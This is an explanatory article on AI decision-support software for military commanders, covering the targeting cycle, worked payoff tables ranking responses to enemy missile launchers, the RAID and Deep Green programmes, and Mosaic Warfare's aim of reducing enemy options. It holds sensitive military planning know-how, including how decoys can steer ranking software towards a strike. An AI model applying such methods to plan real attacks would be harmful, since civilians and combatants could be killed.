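# AI decision support for military commanders: ranking responses to the enemy and keeping humans in the engagement decision

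## What a commander decides and where software enters

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and proposes or ranks options for a person who decides. That person is a commander, the officer who has authority over a force and answers for its actions, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the decision. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, track their own units, nominate targets and, in some cases, suggest responses to enemy actions. A staff of officers collects information, drafts plans and writes orders for the commander, and a decision-support system takes over part of that work.

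Commanders who use this software generally insist that people still decide when to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with a March 2026 post in which the American admiral Brad Cooper promised that humans would always "make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, Cooper wrote that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours, sometimes days, to seconds. Both statements can be true, because many smaller decisions lead up to the decision to shoot, and commanders can use software in nearly all of them.

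### From an enemy move to a chosen response

Suppose an enemy armoured battalion leaves a wood and drives towards a river. A drone films the first vehicles, and a listening post picks up more radio traffic than usual. Somebody at headquarters has to recognise that both reports concern the same battalion and work out what it intends to do. It may be trying to cross the river, move out of artillery range, or feign a crossing to draw defenders away from somewhere else. Intelligence officers list these possibilities and judge how likely each one is, and the decisions that follow depend on that list.

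Next the staff drafts courses of action, each a worked-out way of responding that names the forces, the tasks and the timing. One might send aircraft against the column before dark. Another might blow up the only bridge, move a brigade to the far bank and wait there, or keep watching and hold all forces back. US Army staffs follow a set order, and the Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* has a chapter for each step: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, then the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action. "Analysis" here means playing each course of action against what the enemy would probably do in return. If the bridge is destroyed, the enemy might bring up bridging equipment, use a ford downstream, or stop and shell the far bank. Staff officers note where each plan fails, then compare the plans that still work.

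The commander approves one course of action, changes it, or sends the staff back to work. In practice the choice is often narrower than the procedure suggests. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce the one course of action their commander has already directed, "with two throwaways". This is a teacher's observation and not a survey, but it matters when judging the software, because a commander without a decision-support system does not necessarily have many real options.

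### From the response to the engagement decision

Some responses involve no shooting, but if the commander chooses to strike the column, the strike goes through the targeting cycle, in which forces repeatedly find, identify, choose, approve, strike and assess targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US manual for targeting by forces of more than one service, divides the cycle into six phases. The commander first sets objectives and guidance. Staffs develop and prioritise targets, then work out which weapons or other means could affect them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out their missions, and analysts assess the results.

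This process is slow for planned air strikes. The American air tasking cycle takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that even when it works perfectly, a strike comes three or four days after the guidance from higher headquarters. A battalion on the road will have moved by then, so headquarters treat it as a "dynamic" target. They keep a few aircraft on call for such targets and follow six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

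In the "find" step, a sensor detects something that may be worth striking. Analysts then "fix" it by confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and "track" it by keeping it under watch. In the fourth step, confusingly named "target", the staff checks that a strike would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's standing orders on when it may shoot. Staff officers also estimate the harm to civilians, match weapons and aircraft to the column, and recommend an option, which someone with the authority approves. That approval is the engagement decision, which commits the force to attacking a particular target at a particular time. In the "engage" step, the order goes out and the aircraft attacks. The people controlling the strike keep checking the target's identity throughout, and what they see can still change the decision.

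Planners ranked options as part of this procedure before anyone offered to automate the ranking. They normally want several combinations of weapon and delivery for each target, ranked by effectiveness. But where a strike may kill or injure civilians, or destroy their property, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the decision to authorise it must not be made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", or from casualty estimates alone.

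The choice of a response and the engagement decision are therefore separate, though easily confused. A commander who orders air strikes on the battalion has not yet decided whether to attack any particular vehicle. That decision may come hours later and fall to a different officer, who must judge whether the truck at the rear of the column is carrying ammunition or wounded men. A rule that a person must make the engagement decision does not limit how much software can shape the earlier choice of response.

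### What the software does

Soldiers often call the whole sequence an "OODA loop", a term that comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter observes, orients himself (makes sense of what he has seen), decides, acts, and then observes again. Boyd mostly spoke of operating "inside" an opponent's loop. According to Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), he first defined the OODA loop on paper in his last work, finished in January 1996.

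Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use the loop to place the software. When it analyses raw intelligence and assembles a single picture from scattered data, it serves the observing and orienting. When it generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action, it serves the deciding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who found no single clean definition in the literature, describe an AI-enabled decision-support system by six functions instead. Set against the choice of a response, the six look like this:

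| Function | What the software does | Bearing on the choice of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and supply data, and keeps them in one updated store | Indirect: a ford missing from the store will be missing from the options |
| Generate | Produces information fitted to one user's role, such as likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them | Direct: proposals and rankings come from here |
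| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows, and develop and assess options with them | Direct: the display affects which options a person compares |
| Automate | Drafts and sends the orders and reports that carry out a decision | Follows the choice |
| Share | Passes the store, or a filtered part of it, to other authorised users | Indirect: several headquarters reason from the same picture |
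| Interface | Exchanges data directly with weapon-control and logistics systems | Supplies data before the choice and carries orders after it |

What "generate" produces depends on the user's role. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters might receive a list of threats in order of priority with a suggested unit for each, while a commander responsible for a whole region might receive a warning of unusual enemy behaviour and suggestions for deterring it. "Automate" starts only after a person has chosen. In the Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, the software sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. This shortens the interval between approval and firing, which leaves less time for somebody to notice a mistake.

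Software helps more with some steps than others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it is very well suited to allocation, which means spreading aircraft, crews, weapons and refuelling tankers across a day's missions, because parcel companies solve a similar problem every day. They estimate that allocation could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, using a system that does not exist yet. They expect the hardest part to be getting access to the data, much of which individual units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets. They doubt that software would be reliable at choosing the right weapon and tactics for each target, and would leave that work to experienced people.

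Predicting what the enemy will do is even harder. In a separate report on decision support for commanders, CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are both lacking. A program can calculate when the battalion will reach the bridge, but whether the battalion means to cross it is a question about people. CSET holds that nobody can fully remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do, with or without AI. Any software that ranks responses by how the enemy will answer them therefore has to use some number or assumption for the enemy's behavior.

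### Fifty years of decision support

Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees, in which each answer leads to another question and finally to a recommendation. Over time developers built more specialist knowledge into the trees. By the 1980s the US military was deploying air defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that incorporated expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. When operators switched on the relevant mode, these systems engaged incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. The operator supervised and could intervene, a role soldiers call "on the loop".

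Forty years ago, rule-based software already played a larger part in the engagement decision than most ranking software does now. But air defence was a special case, partly because crews have very little time to respond to an incoming missile. The missile's path also follows the laws of physics, which puts it on the easier side of CSET's distinction.

Machine learning lets developers train a program to find patterns in large amounts of data instead of writing the rules by hand. This made it practical to recognise tanks in drone video or sift radio intercepts at scale. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce text, are the latest addition, and vendors advertise them for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining recommendations. One product can now combine these generations of software. The American company Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform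 uses learned models to detect and track vehicles, rules set by users to trigger alerts, and a plain-language interface for questions. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

If a rule produced the recommendation to strike the column, an officer who is asked why can look the rule up, but a learned model has nothing so simple to consult. A language model can write an explanation afterwards, but the explanation may be wrong. CSET warns that such models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

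### Two ways of narrowing options

People who write about these systems often say that they narrow options, which can mean two things. Software can advise the commander by shortening the list of possible responses, but the commander may then never see the options it left out. The phrase can also mean that the commander picks a response that leaves the enemy fewer options. That is a strategic choice, and the commander has to consider whether a more confined enemy is desirable.

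Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the systems that draw up a commander's list of options "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their hypothetical example, analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets in an area. It combines intercepts, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The revised option uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, and an officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

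People in this example choose the area and the target, set the limit on aircraft and weigh the options at the end, but nobody looks at the candidates that the system ranked too low to notice. Brender's throwaway plans show that human staffs leave things out as well, so the fair comparison is between the software and a staff as filters. A commander can at least ask a staff officer what he left out and why. Whether the commander can get the same information from the software depends on how its developers built it.

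A commander can remove some of the enemy's options and make others more dangerous. If the commander blows up the bridge, the battalion at the river can cross only at the ford. If the commander instead moves a brigade to the far bank, both crossings stay open but become more dangerous to use. Commanders have long reasoned this way with a map and a pencil.

One ranking algorithm can narrow both the enemy's options and the commander's. Suppose the staff has drafted eight responses. A program calculates how many workable replies each would leave the enemy, ranks the response that leaves the fewest first, and displays the top three. Because the same scoring rule, the formula that turns predicted outcomes into a ranking, selected all three, they express the same idea of how to fight. The commander might prefer to leave the enemy battalion an easy retreat because fewer people would die than in a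 battle with a trapped enemy. A response that does this scores badly because it leaves the enemy a workable option, so the commander may never see it.

A program that ranks responses can count only the enemy replies that a person or model has thought of. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example of failed pre-strike analysis in which planners expect the enemy to withdraw, but it counterattacks with its strategic reserve. If the list of enemy replies omits the counterattack, the count is too low, and a response can rank first because of the omission.

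## How an algorithm can rank responses to an enemy move

Ranking software follows a procedure that a staff could do on paper. It starts with a description of the situation, a list of possible responses and a list of enemy replies, gives each combination a number, and sorts the responses by those numbers. The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers that go into it are hard to get right.

Enemy missile launchers appear on the shore of a strait that merchant ships use. They have not fired. A naval commander has to protect the ships, and the staff uses a program to compare responses.

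### From a situation to a sorted list

The program needs the situation as data it can compute with, such as the positions of launchers, warships and merchant ships, the reach of the missiles, and the time a tanker takes to clear the strait. This leaves out much of what people at headquarters know. RAID, an American research system of the 2000s, modelled terrain, including the doors and windows of buildings. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) notes, however, that RAID did not work with spoken or written situation reports. If a patrol boat captain radios that the launcher crews look nervous, the program cannot use the remark until somebody codes it as data.

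Next come the candidates. Officers can write them, or a program can vary the officers' drafts or search through possible moves. Suppose the list for the strait has six entries:

- send merchant ships the long way round
- jam the launchers' radar so that the crews cannot aim
- strike the launchers from the air
- land marines to seize the shore
- bomb the headquarters in a neighbouring country that controls the launchers
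- shell the whole fishing village where two of the launchers may be hiding

The staff or the program then removes every candidate that breaks a hard limit, which leaves three. Landing marines is not feasible because the nearest landing ships are a week away. The commander's orders forbid attacks on the neighbouring country, which rules out attacking the headquarters there. The law of war forbids shelling the whole village because that would treat homes and launchers as one target.

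The algorithm should remove responses that break a legal limit before it scores the rest. If breaking a limit only lowers a response's score by, say, 40 points, a response with enough expected military gain can still rank first. Filtering first prevents this, but only for limits that a program can test, such as a range or a border. A person still has to weigh the harm that a strike might do to civilians living near a launcher.

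The staff must then predict how the enemy might reply. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal for automating military planning, divides this intelligence work into four stages: evaluating the battlespace, analysing it, assessing the enemy's capabilities, and working out the enemy's likely courses of action. Park, Shim and Kim call the process decisive because manoeuvre plans that rest on a wrong prediction may fail and put troops at greater risk. In the strait, intelligence officers estimate a 0.3 chance that the enemy will withdraw the launchers, a 0.5 chance that it will hold them where they are, and a 0.2 chance that it will fire.

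Finally, each of the nine combinations gets a payoff from 0 to 100 that rates how well it turns out for the commander's side. The enemy has its own payoffs, which need not be the reverse of these.

| Response | Enemy withdraws (0.3) | Enemy holds (0.5) | Enemy fires (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute shipping | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Jam the radar | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Strike the launchers | 100 | 75 | 0 |

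Rerouting gets nearly the same score whatever the enemy does, because the ships are mostly out of reach and the detour uses extra time and fuel even if the launchers leave. The strike goes very well if the enemy gives up and very badly if the surviving crews fire.

Only the strike is an engagement, so only the strike would lead to an engagement decision for each launcher. The program still scores all three responses on one scale.

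### Three scoring rules

Write u(a, r) for the payoff when the commander chooses response a and the enemy replies with r, and p(r) for the chance of that reply. The most familiar scoring rule is expected value, the average payoff weighted by the chances:

EV(a) = Σᵣ p(r) × u(a, r)

The strike's average score, weighted by the chances, is 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.2 × 0 = 67.5. Jamming scores 57 and rerouting 49, so the strike ranks first. A staff that uses this rule has to trust its estimates of the chances and assume that the enemy does not look for weak points. It also has to accept ranking responses by their average results. A commander who makes hundreds of similar decisions can accept some disasters in exchange for good results overall, but a commander who faces this strait once may not want to.

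Maximin needs no chances. It gives each response the lowest payoff it could earn, and puts the response with the highest such number first:

score(a) = minᵣ u(a, r)

The worst payoffs are 45 for rerouting, 30 for jamming and 0 for the strike, so maximin ranks rerouting first. This rule is right for an enemy who knows what the commander has chosen and always replies in the most damaging way. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, maximin is the recommended rule when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Real conflicts are seldom like that. Crews who fire on merchant ships can expect retaliation, so firing may be bad for both sides. Maximin also ranks rerouting first even if the chance of enemy fire is one in a thousand, because it doesn't use probabilities.

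Minimax regret compares each payoff with what the commander could have had by knowing the enemy's reply in advance. If best(r) is the highest payoff that any response on the list earns against reply r, then:

regret(a, r) = best(r) − u(a, r)

The program ranks responses by regret, the difference between a response's score and the best possible score against the same enemy move. It finds the largest regret for each response and puts the response with the smallest of these first. If the enemy withdraws, rerouting scores 50 and a strike would have scored 100, so rerouting has a regret of 50. If the enemy fires, the strike scores 0 and rerouting would have scored 45, so the strike has a regret of 45. The program therefore ranks the strike above rerouting.

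| Response | Expected value | Worst payoff | Regret if enemy withdraws | Regret if enemy holds | Regret if enemy fires | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute shipping | 49 | **45** | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Jam the radar | 57 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | **30** |
| Strike the launchers | **67.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Jamming ranks first under this rule, although it is not the best response to any enemy move. The rule suits a staff that has no trustworthy odds and does not assume the enemy is out to do maximum damage, but wants to avoid looking badly wrong afterwards. Unlike expected value or maximin, however, it can change the order of the remaining responses when one is deleted. Suppose new orders say that the strait must stay open, so the staff deletes rerouting from the list. The best payoff against enemy fire drops from 45 to 30, the strike's largest regret also drops to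 30, and the strike now ties with jamming, even though the payoffs for both are unchanged.

The same nine payoffs therefore produce three different top-ranked responses, depending on the scoring rule. Whoever chooses that rule, possibly a software developer months before the launchers appear, determines how much risk the recommendation accepts. If the screen shows only "1. Strike", the commander cannot tell that another, equally reasonable formula would have ranked the strike last.

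### When the strike changes the odds

The calculation so far gave the enemy the same 20% chance of firing whatever the commander did. That is hard to believe. Crews who have just been bombed, and who may lose their remaining launchers in the next raid, have more reason to fire than crews whose radar has stopped working. The formula should use p(r | a), the chance of each reply given the response:

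EV(a) = Σᵣ p(r | a) × u(a, r)

If q is the chance that the enemy fires after a strike, and the chances of withdrawal and holding stay in their old proportion of three to five, the strike's expected value is about 84.4 × (1 − q). At q = 0.2 this gives the earlier 67.5. The value falls to 57, level with jamming, when q reaches about 32%. Above 42% it is also below rerouting, and the strike ranks last. The strike loses first place at about 31% if the extra chance of fire comes entirely out of the chance of withdrawal, and at 34% if it comes entirely out of the chance of holding.

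The recommendation therefore depends on whether bombing raises the chance of fire from one in five to one in three. No intelligence officer can measure such a difference for an enemy who has never faced this situation, and CSET considers predictions about people the hardest kind. This assumes that only the strike raises the chance of fire. If the chance rose equally for all three responses, the strike would rank first until the chance reached about 41%.

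A program could report a threshold, such as "the strike ranks first as long as the chance of fire after it stays below 32%", instead of a score of 67.5. Officers can argue usefully about the threshold but not about the bare score.

### Looking further ahead

One exchange rarely settles an engagement. If the enemy fires while the commander is jamming, the commander responds again and the enemy replies. With three possible responses each time and three possible replies to each, there are nine outcomes after one round, 81 after two and about 3.5 billion after ten. In *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (2022), a US Navy-funded design study, Johnson, Miller and colleagues call for a real-time program that would consider "second, third, and nth order effects" when it recommends tactics, though each further order multiplies the number of cases.

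With many units, the number of possible combinations of actions becomes enormous. Ownby and Kott put the complexity of the city battles in RAID's first tests at 10^10,700. A rough calculation shows how such a number can arise. The two sides had 43 teams and vehicles between them. If each could choose among ten actions at every step, a single step would allow 10^43 combinations, and 250 steps would allow 10^10,750.

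No computer can list all these cases, so designers examine a small part of them. A search tree starts from the present situation and branches into the commander's responses, then the enemy's replies, then the commander's next responses, and so on. The program scores the situations at the ends of the branches and works backwards. It keeps the lowest value (for maximin) or takes the average (for expected value) where the enemy moves, and keeps the highest value where the commander moves.

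The program can skip some branches without changing which response comes out best. Suppose it has already worked out that rerouting guarantees at least 45. It then looks at jamming and finds that the value is 30 if the enemy fires. It can drop jamming without checking the enemy's other replies, because they cannot raise jamming's worst case above 30. This shortcut suits maximin, but computing an average requires every branch, or at least a limit on what the skipped branches could be worth.

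Other shortcuts lose information. RAID used a few rules of thumb to decide which moves to explore, so it could miss a clever move that the rules excluded. A program also has to limit how far ahead it looks. In its first tests RAID looked 30 minutes ahead, and DARPA, the American military research agency that funded it, set targets of one hour and then five hours for later phases. If an ambush takes 40 minutes to close, a 30-minute search can give a high score to a route that leads into it.

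Instead of listing branches, a program can simulate each response many times, drawing the uncertain events at random, and average the results. The strike's payoffs vary so widely that with ten runs each of the strike and the jamming, the estimated difference between them would typically be off by about 12 points, more than the true difference of 10.5. A hundred runs each would cut the error to about four. Designers can save computing time by giving more runs to the responses that are doing well. But extra runs reduce only the random error. If the real chance of fire after a strike is 50% and the program uses 20%, its estimate will still be wrong after a million runs.

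### Weights, wrong models and decoys

A payoff of 75 usually combines several of a commander's goals. In RAID's tests, the score depended on progress towards the objective, enemy deaths, and the avoidance of friendly and civilian casualties. The weights on such factors can determine how responses rank. The programme tuned its weights for each type of mission, and operational experts reviewed them.

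Suppose each payoff in the strait is the average of two marks, one for keeping traffic moving and one for the safety of the commander's own crews and the merchant ships. Averaged over the enemy's replies, the strike gets 80 for traffic and 55 for safety, jamming gets 42 and 72, and rerouting gets 10 and 88. Equal weights give the earlier scores of 67.5, 57 and 49. If safety counts for three quarters instead of half, the scores become 61.25 for the strike, 64.5 for jamming and 68.5 for rerouting, which reverses the order. Neither mark counts the launcher crews or any villagers whom the strike would kill, which has the same effect as giving their deaths a weight of zero.

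The scale can also mislead because it stops at 0. A strike followed by enemy fire scores 0, even if the fire sinks a tanker and starts a regional war. At the original odds, jamming would rank above the strike only if that outcome scored below −52.5. A commander might well think it should, but cannot enter a negative score.

An enemy can also distort the ranking by feeding the program false information. The crews might drive two launchers away in daylight, intending to bring them back after dark. A program that takes this for a retreat might change the chances to 0.6 for withdrawal, 0.3 for holding and 0.1 for fire. The strike's lead over jamming then grows from 10.5 points to 19.5, and the commander becomes more likely to choose the strike, which does worst if the enemy fires.

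Maximin ignores the chances, so this trick would not work on it, but a cheaper one would. If the enemy has no working missiles, the "fires" column drops out, the worst payoffs are 50 for rerouting, 60 for jamming and 75 for the strike, and maximin recommends the strike. If the enemy then builds a few convincing plywood dummies, the "fires" column returns and maximin recommends sending every ship the long way round, which would effectively close the strait.

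Kott and Milks (2016) argue in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* that a cunning enemy can lead software into errors that the enemy can partly predict, and that acting on those errors could be catastrophic. They add that a program's accuracy against one enemy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against a more deceptive one. DARPA's DISCORD programme is intended to make software's advice less predictable. According to the notice carried by FedOps, it is meant to discover a wide range of "genuinely diverse strategies" instead of a single optimised solution, so that commanders can use their own judgement in ways that adversaries cannot predict.

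### RAID: software against a human staff

Park and colleagues observe that public evaluations of complete automated planning systems remain limited because armies and contractors keep the details secret. DARPA's experiments in the RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which ran from 2004 to 2008, are therefore still worth knowing despite their age.

RAID mainly predicted what guerrilla-like fighters would do next in a city battle. The predictions relied on assumptions about the American side's moves, and these assumptions also served as recommendations. One component linked the fighters' behaviour to emotions and goals, another searched through possible movements, and a third looked for deception. A new prediction took two minutes on average and never more than five.

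In 2005 Ownby and Kott's team ran two experiments comparing RAID with human staffs. A commander fought each simulated battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with four experienced assistants, two for operations and two for intelligence. The organisers varied the order. The commander led 18 four-man teams and five Stryker armoured vehicles, while five trained wargamers played the enemy with 20 three-man teams. In interviews afterwards, the enemy players could not say whether they had been fighting software or people.

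The RAID-assisted commander scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs. If each side had an even chance of winning each pair, RAID would win 11 or more about 24% of the time, so this result alone cannot show that RAID was better than the staff. In the second experiment, which had nine pairs, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81%, below the usual 95%. The results fit the programme's goal, which was only that a commander with RAID should do as well as one with a full staff, but they are weak evidence that RAID did better.

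RAID's advantage in prediction was clearer. On average, the staff's predictions of where enemy teams would go were twice as far off as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. In one game, it labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly", and the commander left the flank unreinforced and kept advancing. The team never attacked, but if it had only been waiting, the same label would have left him dangerously exposed. The enemy players attempted nine feints, and RAID detected four while the staff detected three.

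The papers do not settle why much better predictions brought only slightly better scores, but the test conditions may explain part of it. Both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit, so the staff never lacked much information. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could choose only how to carry them out. The games therefore tested RAID's advice but not what commanders would do with it if they were free to refuse it.

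Kott and Milks describe later experiments in which the players knew the positions of only about 20–25% of the opposing force at the start. They compared RAID's estimates of where the rest were with the staff's. They drew a circle around each estimated position and widened the circles until they held half of the real positions, so a smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 metres or less in 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less in 60% of the staff's. It was within 50 metres in a third of RAID's estimates and a tenth of the staff's.

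This is a better result than the game scores, with some limits. Kott and Milks admit that their measure considers only the best half of each estimate and that a stricter cut-off could lead to quite different conclusions. The players also sat in comfortable conference rooms. In real combat, fear and fatigue would probably have hurt the staff more than the software, but broken data links would have hurt the software more.

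The Army then tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, where a company commander used it on the move. It marked likely ambushes, hidden positions and routes of retreat. Kott and Milks, citing press reports, write that the Army was adopting it for its intelligence and command systems. In that role, RAID would help fill in the enemy's columns of a payoff table, and officers would still choose the response.

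### Deep Green: forecasting many futures

The first contracts for DARPA's Deep Green programme came in 2008. The programme started from a problem its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had seen in a brigade headquarters, where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he said that much research at the time aimed at computers that generate options for people to choose from. He wanted officers to write the options and software to show how they might play out. He said a commander who blows up a bridge knows that nobody can cross it, but may overlook that his own supplies can no longer get through and local people can no longer get to work.

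The design had three main parts. Commander's Associate would turn an officer's sketches and spoken instructions into a plan. Blitzkrieg would combine all sides' options to generate many possible futures. Surdu thought that existing combat models favoured outcomes in the middle of the statistical curve, so he asked for outcomes that differed in kind: one side collapses quickly, or breaks off and leaves the winner to decide whether to pursue, or both sides suffer heavy losses and withdraw. The third part, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with incoming reports during the battle, update their likelihoods and warn the commander when a good future was becoming less likely. The first-phase target was to generate three options for each side, analyse them and present the results in less than 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, the whole process was to take three minutes.

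Deep Green thus used ranking mainly to direct the commander's attention. According to the agency's call for proposals, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, the software would drop futures that were becoming very improbable and prompt the commander to prepare options for those becoming likelier. It would also score each future for its value and flexibility. The aim was for commanders to rarely run out of options.

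Two parts of this plan conflict, because Blitzkrieg was supposed to include outcomes that officers did not expect, while Crystal Ball was supposed to discard improbable ones to keep the number manageable. An enemy who wants to surprise the commander will look for a move that seems improbable, so the discarded futures may include the one that matters most. Better likelihood estimates would help, but the enemy would try to make them wrong.

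Officers' reluctance also shaped the design. DARPA acknowledged in its call for proposals that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". It still planned a small effort to generate them, in which software would start by varying options that people had drafted.

The best-documented product of Deep Green is its drawing tool. Army Technology's *DARPA seeks speech sketch interfaces for C2 systems* reports that in the program's third phase, DARPA hired Adapx to build a system that turns speech and sketches into digital courses of action. Soldiers who later tried the system, Sketch-Thru-Plan, preferred it to their existing software for entering plans. It helps officers put plans on the map quickly but does not evaluate them.

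## Reducing the options left to the enemy

DARPA hoped that Deep Green would keep commanders from running out of options. About a decade later the agency funded a study of a more ambitious idea, in which a force increases its own options and thereby reduces the enemy's. The study, *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), was written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington. Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that came up with the concept, so the study was not a detached assessment.

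American forces today consist mostly of expensive ships, aircraft and brigades that can each do many things. A mosaic force would replace some of them with many small, cheap, specialised units, which a commander could combine differently for each task, like tiles. People would set the goals and limits, and software would propose the combinations.

### A contest over options

The Hudson Institute, the think tank where Clark and Patt continued this work, called the goal an "optionality advantage" in a 2021 study, meaning that a force has more workable courses of action than its opponent. Clark and colleagues give the example of an enemy that plans to keep American aircraft carriers away with ballistic missiles. This is a good plan if every air strike has to come from a carrier. If the commander can also use drones, and missiles launched from submarines and uncrewed boats, the enemy has to either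 spread its defences thinly or guess which attack will come. Clark and Patt wrote in Defense One's *Russia Is Teaching a Master Class in 'Decision-Centric' Warfare* (2022) that the side with more options can then wait for the other to commit itself and switch to another option.

Clark also expects the enemy's options to shrink. A commander who starts many actions at once, and decides faster than the enemy, can block some enemy moves before the enemy can carry them out. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark adds feints and probes, which a commander can attempt more freely with expendable units. Deception may persuade an enemy to drop an option that would have worked.

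The Hudson Institute contrasts this with "forecast-centric" planning, in which a staff picks the course of action most likely to succeed, commits to it promptly and releases the remaining forces for other missions. In the strait, a forecast-centric staff might expect the launchers to stay where they are, order the air strike and send the jamming aircraft to another theatre. If the crews then fire, the jammers are no longer available. A staff that values optionality would keep the jammers nearby and delay any decision that rules out others. Walton, who has written with Clark, describes this in his slides as trading efficiency for more options later.

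In the strait, keeping every response available is worth giving up at most 9 points. At the original odds, a commander who could see the enemy's move before choosing would strike if the launchers withdrew (100 points) or held (75) and reroute if they fired (45), for an average of 76.5. Committing to the strike in advance averages 67.5. In practice the gain is less than 9 points, because a tanker cannot take the long way round after a missile has hit it. If the jamming aircraft would do more good than that elsewhere, the forecast-centric staff is right to release them.

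A staff can predict wrongly, as Clark points out in *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, but a staff that wants to keep its options open still needs predictions to tell which ones are worth keeping. When it counts its options, it also has to treat ten versions of an air strike as one if the same air defence battery would defeat them all.

Clark wants decision-support systems to estimate each course of action's chance of success and its effect on the opponent's choices. The simplest way to score that effect is to count the enemy's workable replies, as in the earlier example of the battalion at the river.

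### Counting replies and predicting them

To apply this rule in the strait, the staff needs to estimate how much each outcome is worth to the enemy. The table below gives these payoffs on the same scale from 0 to 100, and its last column gives the commander's own payoff from the earlier table. Suppose the program counts a reply as open if it is worth at least 40 to the enemy.

| Response | Enemy withdraws | Enemy holds | Enemy fires | Open replies | Enemy's best reply | Commander's payoff after that reply |
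|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute shipping | 30 | 80 | 50 | 2 | Hold | 50 |
| Jam the radar | 50 | 55 | 20 | 2 | Hold | **60** |
| Strike the launchers | 10 | 15 | 45 | **1** | Fire | 0 |

If ships avoid the strait by taking a longer route, the enemy has closed it without firing and is content to hold. If its radar is jammed, firing is a poor choice because the missiles will probably miss and the enemy will face retaliation anyway. After an air strike, withdrawing looks like defeat, and holding means waiting for the next raid. Firing the surviving missiles would also hurt the enemy, but it is the best of the three options.

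The counting rule ranks the strike first because it leaves the enemy only one open reply. That reply is to fire, which gives the commander 0. Jamming leaves two open replies but prevents the enemy from firing. The enemy's best reply, meaning the move that serves it best given the commander's response, is then to hold, which gives the commander 60.

The cut-off of 40 is arbitrary, but changing it does not fix the rule. With a cut-off of 50, the strike leaves no open replies, which might look like total success on a screen. But the crews would still act, and firing would still be their least bad option.

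Ranking by best reply also requires less information than counting, because the staff needs only the order in which the enemy prefers its replies. After a strike, the crews prefer firing to holding by 30 points, so the prediction would fail only if the staff had badly misjudged them. After jamming, the crews' preferences for holding and withdrawing differ by only 5 points, so the staff could easily get their order wrong. But that mistake would be harmless, because the commander gets 70 if the enemy withdraws.

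Jamming scored only 30 under maximin because the enemy might fire, but with these payoffs a sensible enemy would not. Game theorists call a conflict non-zero-sum when, as here, one move can hurt both sides. The American economist Thomas Schelling built his theory of conflict on this idea. In the preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy and alliance politics who had not understood that such conflicts could exist until reading the book.

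Predicting a best reply still assumes that the enemy knows its own interests and sees the situation correctly. If the crews mistake jamming for the start of an air raid, firing becomes more attractive to them. Once they value firing at more than 55, it becomes their best reply, and jamming gives the commander 30 instead of 60.

Clark never proposed simply counting the enemy's options. His aim is to stop the enemy from reaching its objectives, and an "insoluble" set of dilemmas is one in which every option is bad for the enemy. The strike in this table meets that standard, since all of the enemy's options are worse after the strike than after rerouting, yet the strike gives the commander the worst result in the table.

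### The Mosaic wargames

CSBA tested the concept in three wargames set around 2035. In the first, an American force evacuated civilians and supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, the force confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, it had to break up a network of radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya, supported by enemy ships and submarines.

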